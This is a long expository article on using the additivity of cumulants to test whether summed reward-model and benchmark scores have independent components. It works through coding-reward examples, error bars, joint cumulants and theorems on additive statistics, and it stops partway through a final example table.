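# Additivity of cumulants as a test of whether a reward or evaluation score splits into independent parts

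## Scores made of parts, and two meanings of "separable"

Cumulants are summary numbers of a probability distribution; the first is the mean and the second is the variance. When two quantities vary independently of each other, every cumulant of their sum equals the sum of their separate cumulants. That property gives analysts a check on any score that is a total of component scores: compute the cumulants of the total, compute those of the components, and compare. If the numbers disagree, the components do not vary independently. Many scores in artificial intelligence are totals, among them the rewards with which developers train language models and the headline results of benchmarks. (Reinforcement learning has an unrelated use of the word: in *The Option Keyboard* (2021) and, more recently, *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026), a "cumulant"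 is a signal that accumulates over time, not a property of a distribution.)

### Rewards and benchmarks as totals

A language model takes a prompt and produces a response. A reward model is a function that gives the response a single number for how well it answers the prompt. Developers usually fit this function to human comparisons between pairs of responses, because writing it by hand is hard (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024, *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models*). Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model toward responses that score higher.

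Developers often write the reward as an explicit sum when a program can check the answer, and computer code is the standard case. In *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation*, Ouyang, Qian and colleagues (2026) defined five component rewards, which they added together in their combined runs: whether the output contains any code, whether the code parses, how well it scores on an automatic style and error checker, how closely it resembles a reference solution, and what share of the tests it passes. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on a similar sum: one point for code that compiles and runs without errors, the share of tests passed, and another point for a short response that passes every test. A component can itself be a sum. The share of tests passed is an average over tests, and *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*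 (2026) describes a version that gives harder tests more weight.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers compare models, and its result is usually the average score over the tasks, or items. An average is a weighted sum with equal weights. For example, HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, gives each problem a weight of 1/164. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes a composite index that takes a weighted average of nine evaluations, with weights from 5% to 15%. These scores all have the form S = w1·X1 + w2·X2 + … + wk·Xk, where the X's are component scores and the w's are weights.

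### Mean, variance, covariance, independence

Suppose a developer samples ten responses to one programming prompt. Two do not compile, four compile but fail the tests, and four compile and pass. X is 1 if a response compiles and 0 otherwise, Y is 1 if it passes and 0 otherwise, and the score is S = X + Y. The distribution of S lists its possible values with their frequencies: 0 with frequency 0.2, 1 with 0.4, and 2 with 0.4.

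| Score | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| X (compiles) | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| Y (passes the tests) | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| S = X + Y | 1.2 | 0.56 |

The variance is the average squared distance from the mean. For X it is 0.8 × 0.2² + 0.2 × 0.8² = 0.16. Its square root, the standard deviation, measures the spread in the same units as the score. Means always add, so the total has a mean of 0.8 + 0.4 = 1.2. The two variances sum to 0.40, but the total has a variance of 0.56.

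The difference comes from covariance, which measures whether two quantities tend to be high together. It equals the mean of the product minus the product of the means. Here the product XY is 1 for the four responses that compile and pass, so the covariance is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.08. The general rule is

Var(X + Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) + 2 Cov(X, Y),

and 0.16 + 0.24 + 0.16 gives 0.56. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations puts it on a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation, which is about 0.41 in this example.

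Two quantities are independent when knowing the value of one leaves the distribution of the other unchanged. The compile point and the test point are not independent: four responses in ten pass the tests overall, but half of those that compile pass and none of the others do. Independent quantities always have zero covariance, but zero covariance does not guarantee independence. Let a tone score be −1, 0 or 1 with equal frequency, and let a second component be 1 when the tone score is −1 or 1 and 0 when it is 0. The covariance is zero and the variances add (2/3 + 2/9 = 8/9), yet the tone score determines the second component. An analyst who compared only variances would miss this dependence, which first shows up in the third cumulant.

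### A distribution of what?

The figures in the table describe ten responses to one prompt. They would change with another set of cases, because a score's mean and variance are defined only relative to a population, the set of cases over which the score varies.

Four populations come up most often. The first is prompts, with one model's score varying from question to question. The second is many responses sampled from one fixed prompt, and this is the population that matters inside Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training algorithm. As Liu, Dong and colleagues set out, GRPO takes a group of responses to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. The third population is models, as on a leaderboard. The fourth is repeated runs of one model on the same test.

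The choice can change a variance severalfold. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, considers a test with right-or-wrong answers on which a model's chance of success varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance of that chance across questions is 1/12, and the variance among repeated answers to the same question averages 1/6. The variance of a single answer to a randomly chosen question is the sum of the two, 1/4. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the first part data noise and the second prediction noise, and warns that a spread measured by rerunning the same questions leaves out data noise.

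The distinction affects which conclusions a benchmark result can support. *New Report*, published by the US standards agency NIST in February 2026, separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the particular questions in a test, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. Its analysis of 22 models found pairs that may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

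Independence also depends on the population, so two parts of a score can be independent within each of two benchmarks but dependent when the benchmarks are pooled. Liu, Dong and colleagues measured how often DeepSeek-R1-7B answered mathematics problems correctly and how often it stayed within 4,000 tokens (the word fragments in which models write). Before their training, it was correct on 93.6% of attempts at the MATH benchmark and stayed within the limit on 74.0%. On AIME, a harder competition, the figures were 55.4% and 14.4%. If correctness and brevity were independent within each benchmark, pooling the benchmarks in equal shares would produce a covariance of about 0.057 and a correlation of about 0.26, because both correct answers and short answers are more common on the easier problems.

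### The rule and the variation

A score can be called separable in two senses. The first is functional additivity, which means that the rule for computing the score is a sum of functions, each of a different feature of the case. This depends only on the rule, not on how often different cases occur. The second is independence, which concerns how the features vary in a population. A score can be separable in both senses, in either one alone, or in neither.

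| | Features independent in the population | Features dependent in the population |
|---|---|---|
| **Score is a sum** | A point for each of two fixed questions answered correctly, over repeated runs of one model with fresh random sampling | A point for compiling plus a point for passing the tests, over responses to one prompt |
| **Score is a product** | A point only if both questions are right, over the same repeated runs | A point only if the answer is both short and correct, over problems of mixed difficulty |

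In the top row, a success is always worth one point, while in the bottom row it is worth one point or nothing, depending on the other feature. An analyst can't tell from a distribution alone which rule is at work, and has to change one feature while holding the other fixed, or read the code.

Statisticians have long distinguished additivity from independence in functional ANOVA (analysis of variance), a technique that writes a function of several inputs as a constant, plus terms that each depend on one input, plus interaction terms that depend on several. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) treats additivity as a restriction on the function that keeps only a few of these terms. Independence is an assumption about the inputs, and the classical construction relies on it. *Counterfactual explainability and analysis of variance* (2024) considers this assumption a major limitation of the variable-importance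 measures based on the technique. When the inputs are dependent, the variance no longer splits into a separate share for each input, even if the function is a plain sum.

The two meanings are easy to confuse. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a reward for a search agent as "five independent pipes" into one total: a correctness score, a reward for grounding the answer in retrieved text, and penalties for cost, repeated searches and malformed tool calls. By independence Verma means that a response collects each component whether or not the answer is correct, which is functional additivity. The parts are very unlikely to be statistically independent, since an agent that searches more incurs a larger cost penalty and has more chances to repeat a search. Verma later multiplied the four behavioral components by a factor that is zero for a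 wrong answer and rises with correctness, so the total was no longer functionally additive in the original five components either.

Many real totals combine sums and products. The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted sum at the top level, but one of its nine evaluations, AutomationBench-AA, scores each task as a product. It multiplies the share of objectives completed by zero if the model broke any guardrail and by one otherwise.

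### Every score is a sum of something

Any score S can be written as X + (S − X) for any X, so the fact that a score is a sum is not informative by itself. If S is the coding total from earlier, which has a variance of 0.56, we can toss a coin for each response and let X be 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The coin has nothing to do with the code, but S is still the sum of X and the remainder S − X. The remainder contains −X, so its covariance with X is −0.25. The variances of X and the remainder are 0.25 and 0.81, which add up to 1.06, and adding twice the covariance brings the total back down to 0.56.

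More generally, *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) observes that any function can be written as a sum if some terms may depend on several inputs together. The sum is informative only if its parts must also meet a further requirement, such as that each depends on a separate feature, or that they vary independently in a stated population.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) uses a less contrived reward, which works as a ladder. A program that parses gets 0.2, one that also runs without crashing gets 0.4, one that also prints some output gets 0.6, and the remaining 0.4 depends on the share of tests passed. This reward exactly equals the sum of four components: 0.2 for parsing, 0.2 for running, 0.2 for output, and 0.4 times the test share. The components are still nested, since a program cannot earn the later ones without the earlier ones, so they are dependent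 over any population in which some programs fail partway up the ladder.

### What the check is for

The cumulant check tests only whether given components vary independently in a given population. The analyst has to supply both the components and the population. The result affects in several ways how a total score should be interpreted.

A component's weight determines how much a one-point change in it moves the total, but its share of the total's variance also depends on how much the component varies. If components are independent, each contributes its squared weight times its variance. Suppose two independent evaluations have weights of 15% and 5%. If their scores are equally spread across models, the first contributes nine times as much variance as the second, but if the second has three times the standard deviation of the first, they contribute equally. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on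 converting musical scores into programs, warns that high-variance components can dominate a summed reward even when the designer gave the others substantial weight. Ouyang and colleagues put their five rewards on a common scale to keep any one from dominating through raw size. Components on the same scale can still have different variances. A 0-or-1 point that half of all responses earn has a variance of 0.25, while one that 99% earn has a variance of about 0.01.

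When components are dependent, it is unclear how much of the score's variance to attribute to each. In the coding example, the variance is 0.56, of which 0.16 comes from compiling, 0.24 from passing the tests, and 0.16 from the two varying together. The last 0.16 belongs to neither component, and any rule for dividing it between them is a convention.

The parts of an average can carry more or less separate information. When nine evaluations rise and fall together across models, averaging them may be close to measuring one thing nine times. If the nine vary independently, a high average reflects several distinct strengths, and two models with the same average can have very different profiles.

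Independence matters most directly for error bars, because the usual formula for the standard error of an average (the standard deviation of that average) assumes it. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, where a model that misreads a passage is likely to miss several questions. The usual formula gave a standard error of 0.44 points. Allowing for dependence among questions on the same passage raised it to 1.34, about three times as much. Dependence can also reduce the standard error when two models are compared. Models that take the same test tend to do badly on the same questions, which makes the covariance of their scores positive, and this covariance is subtracted in the variance of the difference. For a typical pair of models on HumanEval, Wang puts the standard error of the difference at 6 percentage points if the analyst ignores this shared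 difficulty, and at 4 if the analyst compares the models question by question.

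## Cumulants and why they add

To catch dependences that the variances miss, an analyst needs more numbers that add over independent parts, and cumulants supply one for each order.

### Definition

The moments of a score X are the means of its powers: E[X], E[X²], E[X³] and so on, where E stands for the mean over the population. A single function of a real number t contains all of them:

E[exp(tX)] = 1 + t E[X] + t² E[X²]/2 + t³ E[X³]/6 + …

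The logarithm of this function, K(t) = log E[exp(tX)], has a series of the same form,

K(t) = κ1 t + κ2 t²/2 + κ3 t³/6 + κ4 t⁴/24 + …,

and its coefficients κ1, κ2, κ3, … are the cumulants. Equivalently, the n-th cumulant is the n-th derivative of K at t = 0. The first derivative of K is E[X exp(tX)] / E[exp(tX)], which equals E[X] at zero. Differentiating again and setting t to zero gives E[X²] − E[X]², the variance.

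| Cumulant | In terms of moments | In terms of D = X − E[X] | What it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| κ1 | E[X] | | Average level |
| κ2 | E[X²] − E[X]² | E[D²] | Spread |
| κ3 | E[X³] − 3E[X²]E[X] + 2E[X]³ | E[D³] | Asymmetry |
| κ4 | E[X⁴] − 4E[X³]E[X] − 3E[X²]² + 12E[X²]E[X]² − 6E[X]⁴ | E[D⁴] − 3E[D²]² | Weight of the tails |

The third cumulant is positive when the distribution has a longer tail toward high scores and negative when the longer tail is toward low scores. The fourth is positive when extreme scores contribute more than they would in a normal distribution with the same variance. Dividing κ3 by κ2 to the power 3/2 gives the skewness, and dividing κ4 by κ2² gives the excess kurtosis. Neither ratio depends on the units of the score.

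For a bounded score, such as a pass rate, E[exp(tX)] is finite for every t. For some unbounded scores it is infinite for every positive t, even when all the moments are finite. The characteristic function, E[exp(itX)], where i is the square root of −1, always exists because exp(itX) has absolute value 1. *What Are Cumulants?* (Mattner, 1999) defines the n-th cumulant as the n-th derivative of the logarithm of this function at zero, divided by iⁿ. This requires only that the mean of |X|ⁿ be finite, and it agrees with the definition based on E[exp(tX)] where both apply.

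### The proof

Let X and Y be independent and let S = X + Y. Then

log E[exp(tS)]
= log E[exp(tX) · exp(tY)], because the exponential of a sum is a product;
= log( E[exp(tX)] · E[exp(tY)] ), because X and Y are independent;
= log E[exp(tX)] + log E[exp(tY)], because the logarithm of a product is a sum.

So K for the total is the sum of the K functions for the two components. Differentiating both sides n times at t = 0 gives κn(S) = κn(X) + κn(Y) for every n. The same argument extends to more than two mutually independent components by adding them one at a time.

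Only the second step uses independence. De la Cerda (2026), in *A Characterization of the Cumulants as Continuous Moment-Based Statistics*, writes the proof with an imaginary exponent and stops the series at order n, so the proof also covers scores whose moments above order n are infinite.

### Two independent checks

Suppose a program earns one point for passing a first check, which half of all programs pass, and another for passing a second check, which a fifth of them pass. The checks are independent. For a 0-or-1 score with pass rate p, the first cumulant is p, and Mattner cites a recursion that gives the rest: differentiate the current cumulant with respect to p, then multiply by p(1 − p). This gives

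κ2 = p(1 − p), κ3 = p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), κ4 = p(1 − p)(1 − 6p(1 − p)).

The total is 0 with probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, 2 with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and 1 with the remaining probability of 0.5. Its mean is 0.7, so the deviations are −0.7, 0.3 and 1.3. The probability-weighted averages of their squares, cubes and fourth powers are 0.41, 0.096 and 0.3857, so the fourth cumulant is 0.3857 − 3 × 0.41² = −0.1186.

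| | κ1 | κ2 | κ3 | κ4 | Fourth central moment, E[D⁴] |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First check (p = 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.125 | 0.0625 |
| Second check (p = 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.16 | 0.096 | 0.0064 | 0.0832 |
| Sum of the two rows | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.096 | −0.1186 | 0.1457 |
| Total, computed directly | 0.7 | 0.41 | 0.096 | −0.1186 | 0.3857 |

All four cumulants add, but the fourth central moment does not. If A and B are the deviations of the two components from their means, the expansion of (A + B)⁴ contains the term 6A²B². Because the components are independent, the mean of this term is 6 times the product of their variances, 6 × 0.25 × 0.16 = 0.24, which is the discrepancy in the last column. The terms that contain A or B to the first power average to zero because the deviations do. The formula for κ4 subtracts three times the squared variance, and 3(0.25 + 0.16)² exceeds 3 × 0.25² + 3 × 0.16²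 by the same 0.24, so the subtraction cancels the discrepancy. An analyst who compared fourth central moments would wrongly conclude that these two checks are dependent.

Unlike the variance, cumulants beyond the second can be negative, so they can cancel. A check that 80% of programs pass has a third cumulant of −0.096. Adding it to an independent check that 20% pass gives a total that is symmetric, with a third cumulant of zero, even though neither component is symmetric. The fourth cumulant of a 0-or-1 score is negative for pass rates between about 21% and 79%, and positive outside that range. Mattner shows that every cumulant of such a score from the third onward changes sign as the pass rate varies.

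### Weights and the normal distribution

Multiplying a score by a constant a replaces t with at in K(t), so each derivative gains another factor of a:

κn(aX) = aⁿ κn(X).

Adding a constant to the score shifts the mean and leaves every other cumulant alone. For a weighted total S = w1·X1 + … + wk·Xk with independent components, the two rules combine into

κn(S) = w1ⁿ κn(X1) + … + wkⁿ κn(Xk).

If the second check in the example is worth two points, the variance of the total becomes 0.25 + 4 × 0.16 = 0.89, the third cumulant 8 × 0.096 = 0.768, and the fourth −0.125 + 16 × 0.0064 = −0.0226. Heavily weighted components dominate more at higher orders. If the two evaluations weighted 15% and 5% in the previous section have identical score distributions, the first contributes 9 times as much as the second to the variance, 27 times as much to the third cumulant, and 81 times as much to the fourth.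 A comparison of fourth cumulants may therefore depend mostly on one or two components.

A normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ² has K(t) = μt + σ²t²/2. The series has no higher-order terms, so every cumulant beyond the second is zero. *The emergence of French statistics* (2009) credits the proof of this to Thorvald Thiele, the Danish statistician who invented cumulants. No other distribution has this property, so statisticians use the third and higher cumulants to measure departure from normality.

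Averages over many independent items approach this limit quickly. Suppose that in repeated runs a model solves each of HumanEval's 164 problems independently with probability 0.2. A single problem has skewness 0.096/0.16^1.5 = 1.5 and excess kurtosis 0.0064/0.16² = 0.25. Averaging over N items divides the skewness by the square root of N and the excess kurtosis by N, so the benchmark score has skewness of about 0.12 and excess kurtosis of about 0.0015. Higher cumulants are therefore most useful for totals with few components, such as a reward with five terms.

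### When the cumulants exist

The n-th cumulant exists only if the moments up to order n are finite. Bounded scores, such as pass rates, rubric points and most benchmark results, meet this condition at every order. A reward model's output has no built-in limit, and its errors may be heavy-tailed, meaning that very large values are too common for every moment to be finite. For example, if the probability of exceeding x falls off like x^−3.5, the score has a mean, a variance and a third cumulant but no fourth.

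In the extreme case, a distribution has no cumulants at all. The standard Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with very heavy tails, has no mean. Its characteristic function is exp(−|t|), whose logarithm, −|t|, has a corner at zero and so no derivative there. The logarithms still add, so the log characteristic function of the sum of two independent Cauchy scores is −2|t|. An analyst can therefore compare log characteristic functions at chosen values of t instead. *Distributional Statistical Models* (2026) develops "weak" cumulants, which also add over independent sums, for distributions without ordinary moments.

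Tail weight can also be additive. Fritz, Mu and Tamuz (2019), in *Monotone additive statistics on heavy-tailed convolution semigroups*, consider scores whose probability of exceeding n is close to c/n for large n. Such scores have no finite mean when c is positive, but their constants c still add when independent scores are summed, because an extremely large total almost always comes from one extremely large component.

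Even when a high-order cumulant exists, very rare cases can determine its value. Mattner uses a family of distributions that illustrates this. Suppose a score is 0 except in one case in a million, when it is 100. The mean is 0.0001 and the variance about 0.01, but the third cumulant is about 1 and the fourth about 100. Someone who looked at a thousand cases would most likely see only zeros and estimate all four cumulants as zero.

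### Why cumulants and not some other statistic

Unlike cumulants, most summaries of a distribution do not add across independent parts. For example, a check that scores 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise has a median of 0, but the total of two such independent checks has a median of 1, because both fail only 36% of the time.

Thiele worked on cumulants in the nineteenth century. *The Early History of the Cumulants and the Gram‐Charlier Series* (Hald, 2000) reports that he first defined them by a recursion in the moments and only later by the logarithm. According to Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Thiele, Thorvald Nicolai*, Hald suggested that the motive was practical, since high moments grow so fast that they are hard to compute with. Thiele called cumulants half-invariants. According to Mattner, the modern name shortens "cumulative moment functions", a term that Ronald Fisher and John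 Wishart used around 1930, in which "cumulative" refers to additivity.

Gian-Carlo Rota, whom de la Cerda quotes, also credited Thiele with the first uniqueness result. Thiele noticed that the variance is unchanged by adding a constant, adds when independent variables are summed, and is a polynomial in the moments. He then determined all the nonlinear statistics with these properties. De la Cerda's theorem replaces "polynomial" with "continuous". It states that any statistic that depends continuously on the first n moments and adds when independent variables are summed must be a linear combination of the first n cumulants.

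The proof begins with what independent addition does to moments. If X has moments x1, x2, x3 and Y has moments y1, y2, y3, those of X + Y are

x1 + y1, x2 + 2x1y1 + y2, x3 + 3x2y1 + 3x1y2 + y3,

and so on, with binomial coefficients. These are also the coefficients that result from multiplying the series 1 + x1z + x2z²/2 + … by the corresponding series for Y. De la Cerda then rewrites each series, up to order n, as a product

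(1 + z)^a1 · (1 + z²)^a2 · … · (1 + zⁿ)^an

and uses the exponents a1, …, an as new coordinates in place of the moments. Multiplying two such products adds their exponents, so in these coordinates an independent sum is ordinary addition.

For n = 2, matching coefficients gives a1 = E[X] and a2 = (Var(X) + E[X])/2, and both add. In the two-check example, a2 is (0.25 + 0.5)/2 = 0.375 for the first check and (0.16 + 0.2)/2 = 0.18 for the second. These sum to a2 for the total, which is (0.41 + 0.7)/2 = 0.555.

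In the new coordinates, the statistic is a continuous function g with g(a + b) = g(a) + g(b). This is Cauchy's functional equation, and g must be linear if the equation holds on a set with some interior. De la Cerda proves that the set has interior by showing that every list of n numbers close enough to 1!, 2!, …, n!, the first n moments of an exponential distribution, is also the list of first n moments of some distribution. Finally, the first n cumulants are linear in the new coordinates and linearly independent. Since the space has n dimensions, every linear function on it, including the statistic, is a linear combination of these cumulants.

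Mattner had already proved a more general theorem by harder methods. It assumes only that the statistic is defined for every distribution with finite moments, adds over independent sums, and changes little when the distribution changes little, by a measure that gives extra weight to changes far from zero. It does not assume that the statistic depends on moments. Such a statistic is again a combination of finitely many cumulants, and if it must also be nonnegative, it is a multiple of the variance. *Cumulants are universal homomorphisms into Hausdorff groups* (Mattner, 2004) later showed that the constant zero is the only continuous additive statistic defined on all distributions, including heavy-tailed ones.

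An analyst looking for a new additive number to check for dependence will find only combinations of the cumulants among smooth functions of finitely many moments. Mattner notes that for bounded scores, half the range (the distance between the highest and lowest possible values) also adds. The theorem doesn't cover the range because it is not continuous. An outcome with a tiny probability can move the maximum a long way. The range can still expose some dependences. If two one-point awards are mutually exclusive and a case can earn neither, the total runs from 0 to 1, whereas with independent awards it would run from 0 to 2. The compile-and-test score from the previous section passes this test despite its dependence, because its total runs from 0 to 2.

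### Additive statistics that also rank scores

An evaluator who wants a single figure of merit that adds across independent parts also needs it to rank score distributions from better to worse. This requirement rules out most cumulants, but it doesn't apply when checking for dependence.

Stochastic dominance is one way to make "larger is better" precise. One distribution dominates another if it is at least as likely to exceed any given threshold. The variance does not respect this order, since raising a pass rate from 0 to 0.5 raises the variance from 0 to 0.25, but raising it to 1 returns the variance to 0. The mean minus a multiple of the variance does not respect the order either. A score that is 0 nine times in ten and 10 otherwise dominates a score that is always 0, but its mean minus half its variance is 1 − 4.5 = −3.5, below the constant score's 0.

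Mu, Pomatto and colleagues (2024), in *Monotone Additive Statistics*, found all the additive statistics that do respect dominance. For bounded scores, as Fritz and colleagues restate the result, they are the weighted averages, up to a nonnegative factor, of the quantities

K_a(X) = (1/a) log E[exp(aX)],

where a can be any number. Taking a to zero gives the mean, and taking it to plus or minus infinity gives the highest or lowest possible score. In the two-check example with a = 1, the components have values of 0.620 and 0.295, and the total has 0.916, which is their sum up to rounding. With a = −1 the total has 0.515, below its mean of 0.7, because negative values of a give more weight to low scores. The cumulants enter these statistics only in fixed proportions, K_a = κ1 + aκ2/2 + a²κ3/6 + …. For the total with a = 1, the first four terms are 0.700 + 0.205 + 0.016 − 0.005. For a normally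 distributed score the series stops after two terms, which leaves the mean plus a/2 times the variance.

Fewer statistics qualify if they must also handle unbounded scores. Fritz and colleagues proved that only multiples of the mean remain if the statistic has to cover every distribution with a finite mean, or every one with a finite p-th moment for some fixed p above 1. If it has to cover all distributions, only zero remains. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (Pomatto, Strack and Tamuz, 2018) had asked when adding the same independent noise to two scores makes one dominate the other. Fritz and colleagues show that when two bounded scores have different means, adding sufficiently spread-out Laplace noise (two exponential tails back to back) makes the one with the higher mean dominate. An additive statistic increases by the same amount for both scores when the noise is added,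 so the noise cancels, and the statistic must rank the original scores by their means. This is consistent with the result for bounded scores, because Laplace noise is unbounded and its K_a is infinite once it is sufficiently spread out.

Aversion to risk is a different requirement, and it still allows a statistic to depend on the variance. A mean-preserving spread makes a score more variable without changing its mean, and a risk-averse statistic is never higher for the more spread-out score. Fritz and colleagues asked whether this condition singles out the variance among additive statistics, and *Two Moments for Risk-Monotone Additive Statistics* (Whitmeyer, 2026) proved that it does. Suppose a statistic adds over independent sums, is averse to spreads, and equals x for a guaranteed score of x. If it is defined for every distribution with a finite p-th moment, for a fixed p ≥ 2, it must be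 the mean minus c times the variance, for some constant c ≥ 0. If instead 1 ≤ p < 2, so that some of the distributions have infinite variance, it must be the mean alone.

The proof again uses background noise. Whitmeyer takes from Pomatto and colleagues the result that if two bounded scores have the same mean and one has a smaller variance, adding some independent noise to both makes that one less risky in the full sense. The noise adds the same amount to both penalties, so an additive statistic of this kind cannot penalize the score with the smaller variance more heavily. Two scores with equal means and variances must then receive the same penalty. Otherwise, summing many independent copies of each would multiply the difference in penalty until it outweighed any small change in variance that reversed the order. The penalty is therefore an additive, nondecreasing function of the variance,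 so it must equal the variance times a constant c. If infinite variances are allowed, c must be zero. Cutting off the tails of a score with infinite variance further and further out gives less risky scores whose variances grow without limit, so a positive c would make the penalty on the original score larger than any finite number.

Whitmeyer's theorem and that of Fritz and colleagues both assume that the statistic must apply to unbounded scores. When an evaluator's scores all lie between 0 and 1, K_a with a negative a is also additive and averse to spreads. Unlike the mean minus a multiple of the variance, it never rates a dominated score above the one that dominates it.

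## What a failure of additivity measures

The additivity gap of order n is the n-th cumulant of a total minus the sum of the n-th cumulants of its components. For the coding score that gives one point for compiling and another for passing the tests, the gap of order 2 is 0.56 − 0.40 = 0.16, which is twice the covariance of the two components. Higher-order gaps have exact formulas in terms of joint cumulants, which extend covariance to any number of variables. These formulas show which dependences contribute to a gap and how a gap can be zero even when the components are dependent.

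### Joint cumulants

A partition of a list of variables divides it into non-empty blocks. In the form that *Free Component Analysis* (2019) gives, the joint cumulant is a sum over all partitions of the list:

κ(X1, …, Xn) = Σ (−1)^(b−1) · (b−1)! · (product over blocks of the mean of the variables multiplied together within the block),

where b is the number of blocks. Two variables have two partitions, one with X and Y together and one with them apart, so κ(X, Y) = E[XY] − E[X]E[Y], the covariance. Three variables have five partitions:

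κ(X, Y, Z) = E[XYZ] − E[XY]E[Z] − E[XZ]E[Y] − E[YZ]E[X] + 2E[X]E[Y]E[Z].

A variable may appear more than once. If all three variables are X, the formula reduces to the earlier one for the third cumulant of X. In general, the joint cumulant of n copies of X is κn(X).

The joint cumulant of X1, …, Xn is the coefficient of t1t2…tn in log E[exp(t1X1 + … + tnXn)]. If the expectation is written as 1 + u, the logarithm expands to u − u²/2 + u³/3 − …. A partition of the variables into b blocks comes from the u^b term, which has the factor (−1)^(b−1)/b. The blocks can appear in b! orders, so the partition's coefficient is (−1)^(b−1)(b−1)!.

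Adding a constant to a variable does not change a joint cumulant of order two or more, so deviations from the mean can replace the variables. Every partition that leaves a variable alone in a block then contributes zero. If A, B, C and D are the deviations of X, Y, Z and W, what remains is

κ(X, Y) = E[AB],
κ(X, Y, Z) = E[ABC],
κ(X, Y, Z, W) = E[ABCD] − E[AB]E[CD] − E[AC]E[BD] − E[AD]E[BC].

The third-order quantity E[ABC] is the covariance between the product AB and Z. It is positive if X and Y tend to deviate from their means in the same direction when Z is high and in opposite directions when Z is low.

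### The gap for two components

The n-th cumulant of X + Y is the joint cumulant of n copies of X + Y. Each term of the partition formula contains every variable exactly once, so the joint cumulant is linear in each of its n places. Expanding all the places gives 2ⁿ joint cumulants, each with an X or a Y in every place. The order of the places does not matter, and C(n, k) = n!/(k!(n−k)!) of these joint cumulants contain k copies of X and n − k of Y. Write κ(k, n−k) for their common value. The terms with k = n and k = 0 are κn(X) and κn(Y), and the others make up the gap:

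gap of order n = Σ C(n, k) κ(k, n−k), summed over k from 1 to n − 1.

For the first three orders, this is

gap of order 2 = 2κ(1,1)
gap of order 3 = 3κ(2,1) + 3κ(1,2)
gap of order 4 = 4κ(3,1) + 6κ(2,2) + 4κ(1,3).

If A and B are the two parts' deviations from their means, then κ(2,1) = E[A²B], κ(3,1) = E[A³B] − 3E[A²]E[AB], and κ(2,2) = E[A²B²] − E[A²]E[B²] − 2E[AB]². Swapping A and B in the first two formulas gives κ(1,2) and κ(1,3).

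For the coding score, with X for compiling and Y for passing the tests, the formula gives these gaps:

| Order | Sum of the components' cumulants | Cumulant of the total | Gap | Gap from joint cumulants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.16 | 2 × 0.08 |
| 3 | −0.048 | −0.144 | −0.096 | 3 × (−0.048) + 3 × 0.016 |
| 4 | −0.0992 | −0.3616 | −0.2624 | 4 × 0.0032 + 6 × (−0.0224) + 4 × (−0.0352) |

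The two terms of order 3 have opposite signs and partly cancel. κ(2,1) is negative because the two responses that do not compile are furthest from the average on compiling, and both fail the tests. κ(1,2) is positive because the four responses that pass the tests are furthest from the average on the tests, and all of them compile.

The formula also explains the earlier example, in which a tone score is −1, 0 or 1 with equal frequency and a second component is its square. The covariance is zero, but κ(2,1) = E[X⁴] − E[X²]² = 2/3 − 4/9 = 2/9, because the second component is high exactly where the tone score is far from its mean. κ(1,2) is zero, so the gap of order 3 is 3 × 2/9 = 2/3. Bilandzic, Lesch and colleagues (2022) warn about this kind of case in *Multivariate cumulants in flow analyses*, a paper on particle collisions. If (x, y) is always as likely as (−x, y), symmetry makes the covariance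 zero whether or not the variables are independent.

With more than two components, the same expansion gives the gap at each order as a sum, with positive coefficients, of all the joint cumulants of that order that involve at least two different components. At order 2, the gap is twice the sum of the pairwise covariances. At order 3, it contains each κ(Xi, Xi, Xj) three times and each κ(Xi, Xj, Xk) with three different components six times. A reward with five components has 10 such joint cumulants at order 2, 30 at order 3 and 65 at order 4, and each gap combines all those of its order into a single number.

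### Why independence makes every term zero

Suppose the variables in a joint cumulant split into two groups that are independent of each other. The mean of exp(t1X1 + … + tnXn) is then a product of two factors, one for each group. Its logarithm is a sum of two series, each containing the t's of only one group. The product t1t2…tn contains t's from both groups, so it appears in neither series, and its coefficient, the joint cumulant, is zero.

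If X and Y are independent, the copies of X and the copies of Y in κ(k, n−k) form two such groups, so every term of every gap is zero. As before, using imaginary exponents extends the argument to scores whose exponential has an infinite mean.

A joint cumulant is zero when its variables split into independent groups, but ordinary averages of products do not have this property from order 4 on. If the pair X, Y is independent of the pair Z, W, then E[XYZW] = E[XY]E[ZW], which need not be zero. The joint cumulant subtracts this product. *Weak measurement takes a simple form for cumulants* (2007) notes that requiring cumulants to vanish for independent groups uniquely determines the coefficients of the partition formula.

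A nonzero population gap at any order therefore proves that the components are dependent, although a gap calculated from a sample also contains sampling error. Components can also be dependent without producing a gap, and this can happen in several ways.

### Dependence that the variance misses

Suppose two graders independently cast votes X and Y, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and a third component, Z = XY, is +1 if they agree and −1 if they do not. Any two of the three are independent, but together they determine the third. For example, X and Z are independent because, whatever X is, Y is equally likely to be +1 or −1, and so Z is too.

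| X | Y | Z = XY | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 | 3 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |

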